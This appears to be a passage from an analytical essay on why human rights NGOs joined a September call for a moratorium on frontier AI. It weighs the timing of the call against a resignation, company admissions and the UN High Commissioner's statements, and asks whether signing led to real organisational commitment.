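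The June document said that companies unable to prevent or reduce the risk of serious abuses must not sign or fulfill military contracts, and that no technical fix could currently solve the problem. The September signatories applied nearly the same reasoning to the models themselves, arguing that governments should prohibit any system that companies cannot reliably control. To make the case for a halt, the groups could extend an argument about complicity in war crimes that their lawyers already accepted, rather than borrow one from people who worry about superintelligence.

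Media Rights Agenda reached the same position by a different route. Its executive director, Edetaen Ojo, endorsed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, both personally and for the organization, according to its *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’*. Türk was still asking governments to agree on limits less than four months before that appeal's deadline, the end of 2026. The moratorium was a stronger version of a demand Media Rights Agenda had backed for a year, so Coxon's resignation cannot have first drawn its attention to the danger.

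### Four explanations for the timing

#### The traits had changed

Over the summer, the attack on Hugging Face provided evidence for several early links in the causal chain and a company to blame for them. But the issue had not changed on the trait that NGOs value most, bodily harm to identifiable people. The legal frame had not changed much either. On June 18, Türk's office had published a report on states' duties throughout the life of an AI system, centered on human rights due diligence, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. Rights groups had that argument available for three months before they called for a halt.

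The traits explain more about how the signatories wrote their statement than about when they published it. The rights groups took up a danger without victims and presented it alongside harms they could document.

#### Trigger events opened room

These groups issued their call in late September, three weeks after Coxon's resignation. The timing fits the resignation better than the July attack on Hugging Face, since a coalition might need about three weeks to write a text and collect signatures. The attack still mattered, because Türk's office used it to explain his warning and UN News listed it with the resignation among the events that had intensified the debate.

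This case tests Carpenter's suggestion about trigger events more closely than the disarmament campaigns did, because loss of control had no victims beforehand. An event seems to have helped an issue with weak traits get onto these groups' agenda, at least far enough for them to sign the call for a moratorium.

#### The companies' admissions removed doubt

The signatories first supported the moratorium by citing what they called a significant admission, that developers at some of the largest AI companies "now accept the need to slow" development. Greer likewise accepted the executives' description of the danger while refusing to trust them. Such admissions are especially valuable to an NGO without technical staff, which has little other evidence that extinction is more than speculation.

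The rights groups overstated the admission and used a warning about the speed of AI development to justify stopping it. Amodei argued for continuing to develop AI while taking enough time over safeguards. In July, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had asked only for the "option to buy time". Neither Amodei nor the employees called the industry's work reckless, and neither text supports withdrawing models from sale.

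Some advocates saw the industry's warnings as a provocation. Public Citizen criticized the industry for describing dire threats from its own technology, Common Dreams reported. Public Citizen later sued to freeze development of the most advanced models, so its distrust of the companies evidently didn't stop it from acting on the dangers they admitted.

The executives' September calls came just after Coxon's resignation, as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* noted, so the dates don't show how much the admissions and the resignation each influenced rights groups. The resignation may have influenced them mainly by pushing chief executives to speak. But the companies had made similar admissions in June and July without prompting rights groups to call for a moratorium, so admissions alone were apparently not enough.

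#### Groups followed one another

The wording suggests that the drafters had read Türk. He wrote in his letter that no company should "decide by itself which risks the world must accept". Two weeks later, the signatories wrote that a few private companies must not "determine what level of danger the public should accept". His spokeswoman had said in early September that frontier capabilities seemed to be advancing faster than the safeguards, and the signatories made almost the same point. The phrases are common enough that the resemblance could be a coincidence, but two such similarities within three weeks make that less likely.

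Türk may have made the subject safer for human rights groups. An NGO that warned of extinction in 2023 risked sounding like a technology executive or a science fiction fan. After September 7, it could cite the UN's most senior human rights official. He did some of what a gatekeeper NGO does by showing that the issue deserved his field's attention.

NGOs probably influenced Türk as well. Before September, two digital rights coalitions had held a session with his office on how to put AI red lines into practice, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*, so some of the ideas in his speech may have come from NGOs. He also never asked for a moratorium, so the signatories were not simply repeating him.

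The most plausible account combines these explanations. Some of the groups already had an argument for stopping dangerous AI and the contacts to circulate a statement quickly. The resignation and the executives' response made that argument urgent, while Türk gave it respectability. This account is based on public texts, in which organizations give the reasons they expect others to accept. Interviews with the drafters, or with groups that declined to sign, could show that the main cause was more ordinary, such as the work of one energetic organizer with many contacts.

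### Did signing become adoption?

The signatures do not show that any group has committed staff or money to the moratorium. The three demands call for action by governments, companies and investors, but not by the signatories. By contrast, Ekō asks the public to sign its petition for the Pro-Human AI Declaration and promises to deliver the names to policymakers and executives, which gives someone continuing work.

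The known follow-up to the joint statement is modest. The Business and Human Rights Centre's opinion piece *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse* appeared online on September 30, the day after the statement. Its title makes catastrophe the main concern, which the joint statement did not. On October 9, Media Rights Agenda publicized that it had signed the statement and reprinted the text. Both helped spread the message, but neither required much time or a change in an organization's plans for the year.

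It is unclear whether any signatory had given the moratorium its own staff or budget by December. Public Citizen's November lawsuit is the strongest sign of adoption by an established NGO, but it should not be credited to the September statement. The lawsuit grew out of American consumer law and seeks action from a California court rather than from the world's governments.

The signatories' fields suggest which of them are most likely to do more than sign. A corporate accountability group could press investors about their holdings with its existing staff. A digital rights group could ask its government to require incident reports. A group that works on education or gender justice would have to create a new role, and nobody on its staff would lose anything if the group stopped working on the moratorium.

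The demand for treaty negotiations will be the hardest to sustain. TechRadar reported in mid-September that China had called the American companies' proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". That proposal was milder than a moratorium, which would need China's agreement. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have kept staff at UN meetings for more than thirteen years and still do not have one. An NGO that took up the frontier AI moratorium would need to plan for work on that scale while asking for an immediate halt.
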